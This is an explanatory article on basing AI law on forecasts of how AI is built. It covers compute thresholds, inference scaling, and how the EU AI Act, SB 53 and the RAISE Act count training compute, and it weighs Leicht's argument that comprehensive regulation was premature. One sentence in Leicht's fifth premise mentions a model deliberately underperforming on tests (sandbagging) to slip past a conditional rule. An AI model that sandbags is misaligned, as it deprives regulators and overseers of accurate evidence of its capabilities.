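# Forecasting how AI technology will develop, as a basis for law

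## What it means to base a law on a forecast of AI technology

Much of AI law is older law, such as the law of fraud or negligence, which applies to AI roughly as it does to any other product. More ambitious statutes place duties on AI developers in particular, often before any harm has occurred. Drafters of these statutes must decide which systems to cover, which companies have the duties, and when in a system's life the duties begin. Sensible answers depend on how developers build AI. Because statutes take a long time to draft and stay in force for years, drafters also need some idea of how developers will build AI several years later. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether anyone can know that well enough to legislate on it.

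### How developers build and use a model

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It adjusts them when the network makes mistakes, and after enough examples the mistakes become rarer. A network's architecture is how its units connect and pass information to each other. Most leading general-purpose models share one architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. A transformer has an "attention" mechanism that picks out the most relevant parts of the input, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

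Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a gauge of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text.

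Post-training then turns the raw model into a usable one. Much of this work is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Kaplan points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics between the end of pretraining and its release while its pretraining loss stays the same.

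Inference is the use of the finished model. Every answer takes some computation, and "reasoning" models use far more than their predecessors because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers build AI agents by connecting models to tools, such as a web browser or a memory, and adding software that lets the model plan and act for a while without supervision.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Our World in Data, which publishes figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But more training compute does not reliably mean a better model. Citing Anthropic's own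 statements, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Some of those models advanced the state of the art.

Training is also only part of the computing bill. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the lifetime compute of a model, leaving out constant factors, as

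C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the pretraining data, d the number of questions users ask the model, and I the number of tokens it generates per answer. For a model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Ord suggests N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pretraining then takes about 10²⁵ operations and a single answer about 10¹⁵, so after ten billion answers, answering questions has taken more computation than pretraining. If each answer becomes a hundred times longer, as it might in a reasoning model, this happens after a hundred million answers. The pretraining run is the same in both cases. But most of the computation has moved from one large event, usually in one place, to many small ones that a company can spread over many data centres, so an inspector would have to look elsewhere.

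### Forecasting capability and forecasting method

The technical trajectory of AI is the path its development takes, meaning which methods drive progress, what resources they need and who can use them. A paradigm is the method that accounts for most of the gains in capability in a given period, such as scaling up pretraining with larger models and more text. In the economics of innovation, Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, used "paradigm" for an accepted pattern of solving a chosen class of technical problems, and "trajectory" for the ordinary progress engineers make within that pattern.

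A snapshot is an assessment of current technical trends used as a forecast of where they lead. For example, a drafter in 2023 relies on a snapshot if they notice that the largest training runs produce the best models and write a statute that assumes this will continue. The statute can go wrong even if the observation is accurate for 2023.

People often confuse forecasts of how capable AI will be by some date with forecasts of the method that will get it there. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was much less specific about method, writing that developers start scaling up something different every once in a while, without trying to name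 what would come next.

The forecast of capability did not need to identify which ideas would produce future gains, because it extrapolated a trend that combines the effects of many methods. According to Amodei, spending more on training improves results smoothly, all else equal. For example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better techniques reduce the cost of each result, so one that doubles efficiency would achieve the 40% result for $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements together increase efficiency by a factor of about four a year.

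A forecaster can correctly predict what AI will be able to do but be wrong about how developers will achieve it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capabilities kept improving during 2025, but the improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier improvements had come largely from bigger models, more data and more computation in pretraining. Someone who had predicted steady progress through ever larger pretraining runs would have been right about the progress but would have overestimated the role of pretraining.

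A lawmaker can be sure that very powerful AI is coming and still have little idea how to write the statute. A forecast of capability mainly helps in deciding whether to legislate and how urgently. A forecast of method helps with the drafting because it affects whether duties should attach to a model, to the product built around it or to the company, what a regulator should measure to find the systems that matter, and whether an inspection before release would catch much.

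### Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

The word "paradigm" is unclear when applied to the reasoning models that arrived in late 2024. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, with a chart of its scores on a difficult mathematics test. The scores rose when OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning, and also when the model used more to answer each question. Developers had found something new to scale, but it is hard to say whether that makes reasoning models a new paradigm or an extension of the old one.

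Ord reports that laboratory leaders had been suggesting continuity, and cites Amodei's remark that "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit" from time to time. Much supports this view. Reasoning models are still transformers built from a pretrained model, and developers still improve performance by using more computation. Ord cites work in which using ten times more inference compute often improved results as much as using three to ten times more pretraining compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a study that used chess as its test bed, also found that the performance reinforcement learning can attain depends in part on the pretrained model.

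However, the context of Amodei's remark weakens it as evidence for continuity. It comes from a passage headed "Shifting the paradigm", in which he goes on to call reinforcement learning for reasoning a powerful new paradigm. He places it at an early point on its own curve, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

Ord thinks the continuity reading may be a mistake. More pretraining improves a model generally and raises the cost of everything it does. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and tasks whose answers someone can check, and a user can buy a thousand times more of it for one hard problem and none for the next. The returns also look different. In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from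 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that this comparison rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given capability level falls quickly anyway.

The pace of progress offers some evidence for a real break. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the method behind reasoning models reached Anthropic later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code, and the dates alone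 are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

The word "paradigm" is also used much more broadly. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese research company, uses "the current paradigm" to mean scaling transformers with more data and compute, and asks whether a different one might be necessary. In that sense, GPT-4 and o1 belong to the same paradigm.

If a paradigm is the method that accounts for most of the gains, as defined above, reasoning models probably count as a new one. This is uncertain because the gains are hard to attribute to one method. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3, an already strong pretrained model, and there is no clean way to divide the credit for R1's abilities between the two stages.

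Lawmakers cannot leave this question to engineers, because the two readings lead to different statutes. Several laws and proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties apply. Ord's rule of thumb for comparing models adds the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra pretraining to 0.7 times the orders of magnitude of extra inference. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷. Its training compute could therefore be far below a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ even though it performs like models far above that threshold.

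The natural fix for a drafter who believes in continuity is to add inference compute to the total. Ord objects that coverage would then depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself. The law would shift from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses, which is harder to write and enforce. The situation is less clear if developers use the extra inference compute internally to train the next model. Training compute would still be high, but outsiders might not see the results until release.

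The change also affected which companies could compete. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that several companies could for a while produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model, because the reinforcement learning stage was still cheap. Amodei expected this to end as spending rose. A rule written for a handful of firms would have fitted the industry differently in each of those periods.

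Continuity seems to be a reasonable description of how AI capability grew but a risky basis for drafting law. A regulator has to find the model, name the responsible company and pick a date for the inspection, so they can't treat pretraining and inference as two ways to get the same improvement, as an engineer can.

### Leicht's argument that comprehensive regulation was premature

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed the amendment (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the moratorium had been a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies.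 White House technology advisers had also backed it.

Right after the vote, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht welcomed the result in *A Moving Target* (2025), but asked the winning side when it is too early to regulate a technology that moves this fast. The answer depends on two kinds of evidence, leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator is a measurement that moves before the change it is supposed to signal. Where companies put their computing power may be one, since they need the chips before they can train the models. A lagging indicator, such as employment or economic growth, moves only after the change has had effects. By then there is much less doubt that something has happened, but also less time to respond.

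Put as a series of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Decisive parts of any major AI law depend on the paradigm. Leicht's own snapshot in mid-2025 was of agents that work alone for long stretches, trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning and hungry for inference compute. If it held, job losses would probably come sector by sector, beginning with work such as software engineering, where data are plentiful and results are easy to check. Records of how people do their jobs would become valuable, and lawmakers might want rules for their sale. The size of a pretraining run would be a weak guide to which systems need regulation. These conclusions do not carry over to AI built in other ways, and Leicht doubts that they carry over even to transformers that owe more to pretraining.

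2. Snapshots of the paradigm are unreliable. Leicht's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In Leicht's telling, its authors repeatedly aimed at the technical paradigm of the day and found soon afterwards that developers had moved on.

3. Leading indicators do not repair the snapshots. The best chips suit almost any application, and owners can divide a large cluster and rent it out in pieces, so the buildings and the hardware reveal little about next year's method. Nobody could have foreseen the turn to reasoning models from publicly traceable compute, Leicht argues. Research is no clearer a guide. Some ideas are a long time coming, as the transformer was, and others become public only when a developer has already put them into a product.

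4. Lagging indicators come too late. Waiting for measurable effects is fine if those effects build up gradually. But practical ability jumped when developers trained models to follow instructions, and again when they let them reason for longer. A jump of the same relative size from a technology that is already useful and widespread could do its work before the quarter's growth figures came out. Even a minor improvement might carry systems past an important point, for example the point at which they can contribute to AI research at scale.

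5. Rules that avoid the question are too thin, and conditional rules are too hard to specify. A paradigm-independent rule applies in the same way whatever method drives progress; protection for whistleblowers, reporting duties and outside testing are examples. Leicht supports all of these and thinks them far too small for the problem. A conditional rule is one that a legislature passes now and whose duties begin only when some stated condition comes true. If the condition is vague, such as the verdict of an expert panel, companies cannot plan around it. If it is a precise test score, a developer can train its model to the test, or have the model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

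Leicht concludes from these that nobody knew enough about advanced AI in July 2025 to regulate it comprehensively, but does not conclude that state laws should be banned. Quick action might become necessary, and in the meantime legislatures could usefully work on transparency, the government's own expertise and society's resilience to shocks. Leicht wanted policy advocates to find either reliable criteria for recognising a paradigm that will last or a form of conditional rule that politicians would have some reason to pass.

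Leicht writes that lawmakers who take up an issue want a solution to offer with it, and that advocates who describe AI as an enormous danger and then ask for reporting requirements give them very little to campaign on. Conditional rules have a similar problem, because a politician gets little credit for a law that does nothing for years. This political part of the argument is about legislatures, so whether it is true doesn't depend on how AI develops.

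The argument needs all five premises, so it fails if a snapshot stays accurate for about as long as a statute needs, if some indicator gives enough warning, or if somebody can draft a rule of either kind that is both strong and workable. Accurate forecasts of capability do not refute it by themselves, because Leicht is mostly concerned with uncertainty about the methods developers will use. Such forecasts matter mainly to conditional rules. If a duty begins when AI can perform some task, a regulator must be able to tell when that has happened, but nobody has to predict how developers will achieve it.

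### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem predates modern AI. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), with nuclear power among the leading cases. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", in words quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may choose ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

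Collingridge worried that a technology's social consequences are hard to predict, whereas Leicht doubts that anyone can predict the technology itself. They also see different dangers in delay. In Collingridge's account, control becomes difficult because industries and habits have grown up around the technology. Leicht is concerned about a sudden jump in ability that leaves no time for habits to form. Leicht also sees a danger in acting early, because a mistaken law could become entrenched, as a technology can, and remain an obstacle.

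Both dilemmas can be stated too strongly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that a new technology does not always bring unfamiliar risks. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand well, and regulators have managed many such cases. But the article counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description.

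In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) start from Collingridge's dilemma but are more hopeful than Leicht. They argue that the technologies that will have the largest impact are already attracting research attention and making progress, so governments could anticipate much of that impact by continuously measuring AI research and deployment.

In response to the dilemma, Collingridge's 1980 book recommends making mistakes survivable by keeping several options open, choosing technologies whose performance suffers less from error, and preferring decisions that people can correct later. A system of many small units, for example, is easier to change than one with a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling think many who cite the dilemma have missed that Collingridge did not see it as a reason to give up.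 Collingridge was writing about the choice of technologies, but a legislature has a similar choice between a statute it can amend easily and one it can't.

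## What AI laws assume about how AI is built

Leicht starts from the claim that decisive parts of any major AI law depend on the paradigm under which AI is built. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted laws that impose duties on developers of the most capable models, so the claim can be checked against the texts of those laws.

Technical assumptions can enter an AI law in four places. The first is the trigger for coverage. A compute threshold, for example, assumes that the models most in need of rules are the ones that took the most computation to train. The second is the thing regulated. Duties attached to a model make more sense if the danger lies in the trained weights than if it comes from tools and software added later. The third is the moment when duties apply. An inspection before release is useful mainly if the model's abilities change little afterwards. The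 fourth is the bottleneck, the scarce input that a regulator watches to find developers. Advanced chips are the usual choice, on the assumption that nobody can build a leading system without a great many of them.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major regulation of leading models then in force or in draft assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. This assumption was convenient for governments because large runs need chips and electricity in quantities that officials can track. Researchers could also roughly predict how good a model would be from the size of its run, which gave regulators some warning. And only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, so a law could apply only to them.

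### The AI Act's moving target

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put most of the duties on systems for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. An annex defined AI by listing techniques, and the final Act replaced that list with a general definition. The rest of the design required little knowledge of engineering, but it assumed that a system has an identifiable purpose. A model that can write a poem, screen job applicants and debug software does not fit that assumption well.

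National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their common position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. Negotiators added the compute threshold last, in the talks that ended with a political agreement on 9 December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Leicht describes the general-purpose rules as a last-minute provision tacked onto the Act. That description is accurate for the threshold but slightly exaggerated for the other rules, which legislators had discussed for more than a year.

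Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or after learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

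Caputo expected the number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with few staff cannot test every model and can use the number as a cutoff. Caputo also thought the word "model" was a problem, since systems and agents built around models were becoming important sources of risk. It was also unclear which models counted as general-purpose, and Caputo asked whether GPT-3 or even GPT-2 would.

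Two later documents dealt with some of this. Developers can sign the code of practice of 10 July 2025 to help show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories consider a model's tools, surrounding software and inference compute when they assess its risks. The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. GPT-3, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train, would have counted as general-purpose, but GPT-2 would not have.

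The guidelines also introduce an assumption that large changes in a model's ability require large amounts of computation. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. But the early reinforcement learning behind reasoning models brought large gains for little money, as Amodei observed.

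The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including with fines, began to apply on 2 August 2026, more than five years after the Commission published its proposal. GPT-3 had been released ten months before the proposal.

Leicht seems only half right to count the turn to reasoning models as the second time developers changed their methods after lawmakers had drafted rules for the old ones. Caputo thought the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be stretched quite far to cover reasoning models. But recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, and mentions synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. That includes the reinforcement learning that makes a reasoning model, but not inference, the computation later used to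 produce its answers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the Act with the American executive order on AI and the emerging British rules, and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference.

### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Caputo notes that GPT-4 and similar models already qualified under the European rule, while the American order was aimed at models that companies had yet to build. The order required companies to report planned training as well as training under way.

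The order had a second trigger for computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently did not think one number could measure danger in every field. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

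California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose training computation cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and have a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

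Leicht believes that the leading models of mid-2025 would have been hard to classify under SB 1047. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which was one of the best models of its time, supports this. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said that it was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It would therefore have fallen below both the compute and the cost thresholds in the bill.

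Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the cost test. Any developer that has trained or begun to train a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer", and one with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer with further duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally. Any frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model at or before its release.

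New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill had a cost test like SB 1047's and a clause for distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

| Law | Compute threshold | What counts towards it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Everything meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
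| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological sequence models | Computing power used in training, without further detail | Revoked |
| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and a cost of $100 million | Training, with a separate test for fine-tuning | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In effect since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Largely as in SB 53, after amendment | Signed; duties begin in January 2027 |

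Unlike the executive order, SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning. Its drafters adjusted the definition after seeing reasoning models arrive. Lawmakers can evidently learn about a new paradigm after it appears, but this does not make them better at anticipating the next one.

### How far inference can stretch a small model

None of these totals includes the computation a model uses after release. Ord's rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much they could leave out. It counts each tenfold increase in inference computation as about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pretraining computation.

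In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is given 10,000 times the usual inference. The exact exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model is equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. For legal purposes, its total is still 10²⁴, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would need about 27 times the usual inference to match a model trained at the European threshold of 10²⁵, and about 720 times to match one trained at the American threshold of 10²⁶.

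The result depends heavily on the 0.7 figure. The studies Ord cites give a range from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5 the example model only just reaches 10²⁶, and at 1 it reaches 10²⁸. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas because the benefit varies so much from task to task.

A model can also use only a limited amount of extra inference. Ord wrote in early 2025 that many techniques reached a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more computation might waste most of it. But developers were raising that limit quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model. Ord thought the company's "deep research" agent, built on o3, might already do better than a system pretrained with 10²⁶ operations.

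The computation needed for each answer gives some protection against harms that grow with the number of users, but much less against a single attacker who needs a few very good answers. If the example model had GPT-4's ratio of ten training tokens per weight, about 300,000 answers at this strength would take as much computation as training the model did. A small company could not offer such answers to millions of people.

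Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified three ways around a training threshold besides extra inference: fine-tuning a smaller model that someone else has pretrained, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. Unlike extra inference, these methods involve some training that a regulator could try to count.

As a possible fix, Ord suggests that the law could cover every model above 10²⁶, plus any model above a lower line such as 10²⁴ if its developer has trained it to benefit from a lot of inference. Ord admits that this is more complicated and leaves fewer clear boundaries. Most leading models now receive such training, so the rule would also bring the real threshold close to 10²⁴ for most of the field.

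### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date even without a change of paradigm, because developers find better methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that this algorithmic progress is usually defined as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, because of better software. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took C operations takes C / rᵗ after t years.

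| Yearly reduction factor | Reduction after four years | Time for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 81 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 | about 1,300 times | 1.3 years |

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10²⁶ operations because it is worried about what models of that size can do. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could build an equally capable model four years later with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If it falls by a factor of six, the developer would need less than 10²³, which is below the threshold above which the European guidelines treat a model as general-purpose.

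Published estimates vary even more than the table shows. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites a standard estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 3× per year, based on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is between 16× and 60× per year. By contrast, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates about 1.6× per year, which would mean less than a sevenfold reduction in four years.

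Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The estimate of 1.6 holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and measures "catch-up" progress, using the models that needed the least training compute for their ability at a given time. Catch-up progress seems closer to what a lawmaker needs to know, because a compute threshold meant to capture a dangerous ability fails when anyone can reproduce that ability with less compute, and it doesn't matter much whether they do it with a clever algorithm or better data.

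A single yearly rate of progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations experimentally. Most gave small improvements that were the same at every scale and together came to less than tenfold. The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the move to transformers from an older architecture called the LSTM, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training data. If that is right, developers with small computers have gained less from progress than the averages imply, and a threshold might erode more slowly as a capability moves to smaller runs.

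Meanwhile chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, so training runs that use a given number of operations become more common. A fixed threshold can therefore miss small models with abilities that used to require large ones, while covering more and more companies that are nowhere near the frontier. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill by Anthropic because its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anthropic wanted the lower threshold because leading models could stay under the higher one.

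### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Anthropic's evidence for its position is Kaplan's statement on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his explanation that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capability. Kaplan also thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

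This is directly relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. It is less relevant to the European rule, which uses 10²⁵, because a model can use far less than 10²⁶ operations and still exceed the European threshold, and Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model.

The American laws may still apply to Anthropic. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10²⁶. If any one of them did, SB 53 applies to the company. It clearly applies to OpenAI if the estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra is even roughly correct.

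But many of SB 53's duties concern only frontier models. A covered company has to publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold, but it doesn't have to publish one for a model below it, however capable. Its safety framework also has to address its frontier models. So some of a covered company's best models can fall outside these duties. If Kaplan's prediction about future training runs comes true, a new competitor could match the most capable models without coming under the law.

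Nesov guesses that the first version of Fable needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods that became available later in 2026 made training three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a new model of the same ability would need 10²⁶ operations. The law covers only models that use more than that, so it would not cover the new one. Nesov based these guesses on published charts and prices, not on Anthropic's records, but the standard estimate is that training becomes about three times as efficient each year.

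The answer may also depend on how one counts computation. Distilling a model from a larger one can save a great deal of computation because the larger model has already been trained. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data towards the new model's total. SB 53 lists later changes to an existing model but doesn't mention the computation used to produce training data with another model. Two regulators could therefore reach different totals for the same model. Anthropic's announcement does not give enough detail to work out either total.

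机器之心 reports that Anthropic had been calling since June 2026 for the threshold in American law to be lowered to 10²⁵. The new figures support that campaign, so Kaplan is not a neutral source. But a lower threshold would place more duties on Anthropic, and no outsider is better placed than Kaplan to know how much computation the company used.

### Is a crude filter good enough?

The best-known defence of thresholds comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argued in 2024 that training compute is a good first filter, without claiming that it measures danger. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, it is fairly easy to measure, and a cloud provider can check it. It also tends to single out the few companies that can afford to comply. In their view, regulators should use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then rely on other evidence to decide what a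 developer must do. They also expected governments to update the threshold and combine it with other criteria.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, called compute thresholds shortsighted in a paper published the same year. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk does not always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore what happens when people use a model. Her examples included small models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier.

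Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a position between these two in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had requested around the time of the SB 1047 veto. They advise lawmakers not to use training compute alone, and say that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. Among other objections, they note that algorithms are improving fast, that compute use is shifting towards inference, and that training compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. Of the more than 60 responses to their draft, some wanted a stronger rejection of compute thresholds and others called them necessary, but all that discussed the thresholds acknowledged significant flaws.

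Better measures of danger than compute are available only later. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but can evaluate a model only once it exists and measure its effects on society only after release. A law that must apply before training, as SB 1047 would have, therefore has little to use except compute and cost.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. The remaining question is which kind of mistake the filter makes. If it catches a harmless model, a second look can correct the mistake, though the developer loses some time and money, whereas a dangerous model that it misses gets no second look. Heim and Koessler's defence deals well with the first kind of mistake. Ord's calculation and Kaplan's figures are about the second, which has become more likely since 2024.

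A compute threshold that misses some models matters less if the law can cover them another way. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, using criteria such as test results, the size of its training data or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. The European threshold is therefore a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler proposed. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model in California, and no official there can make it one without a change in the law.

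SB 53's revenue test adds to the problem by exempting developers with modest revenue from the heavier duties, even if they train a model with well over 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against sorting developers by ordinary measures of company size because small firms, such as DeepSeek, can build influential models.

### Which parts of a law depend on the paradigm

Much of what these statutes require depends little on how developers build AI. A company can publish a safety plan, report a serious incident or refrain from punishing a whistleblower whether its progress comes from pretraining or from a method not yet invented. Rules about particular uses, such as the high-risk categories in the Commission's 2021 proposal and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, are also fairly independent of method. Caputo thinks China's experience of tracking large numbers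 of algorithms may make it the country best prepared for a change of paradigm.

These laws depend on forecasts mostly through their scope. A duty to report incidents needs no forecast, but a law must also specify who has to report, and all the laws in the table do so at least partly with a numerical threshold from the pretraining era. When that threshold becomes outdated, even well-designed duties stop applying to the models they were written for.

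The timing of legal duties depends somewhat less on how AI is built. SB 53 requires model reports at release, by which time a model may have been in use inside the company for months. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which scored well above anything the company had released. California separately requires summaries of internal risks, which cover part of the period before release regardless of how the model was trained.

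Export controls on chips are the hardest case because they work only while chips are a bottleneck in AI development. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three tiers and limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips a year unless the buyers met security requirements. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Caputo argued that such controls would become useless if better algorithms or data replaced computation as the main route to progress.

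According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The amount of computation used in a single training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do, but a company's total supply of chips still seems to matter a great deal. Chip controls and thresholds for training runs therefore rest on different assumptions, even though both concern computation.

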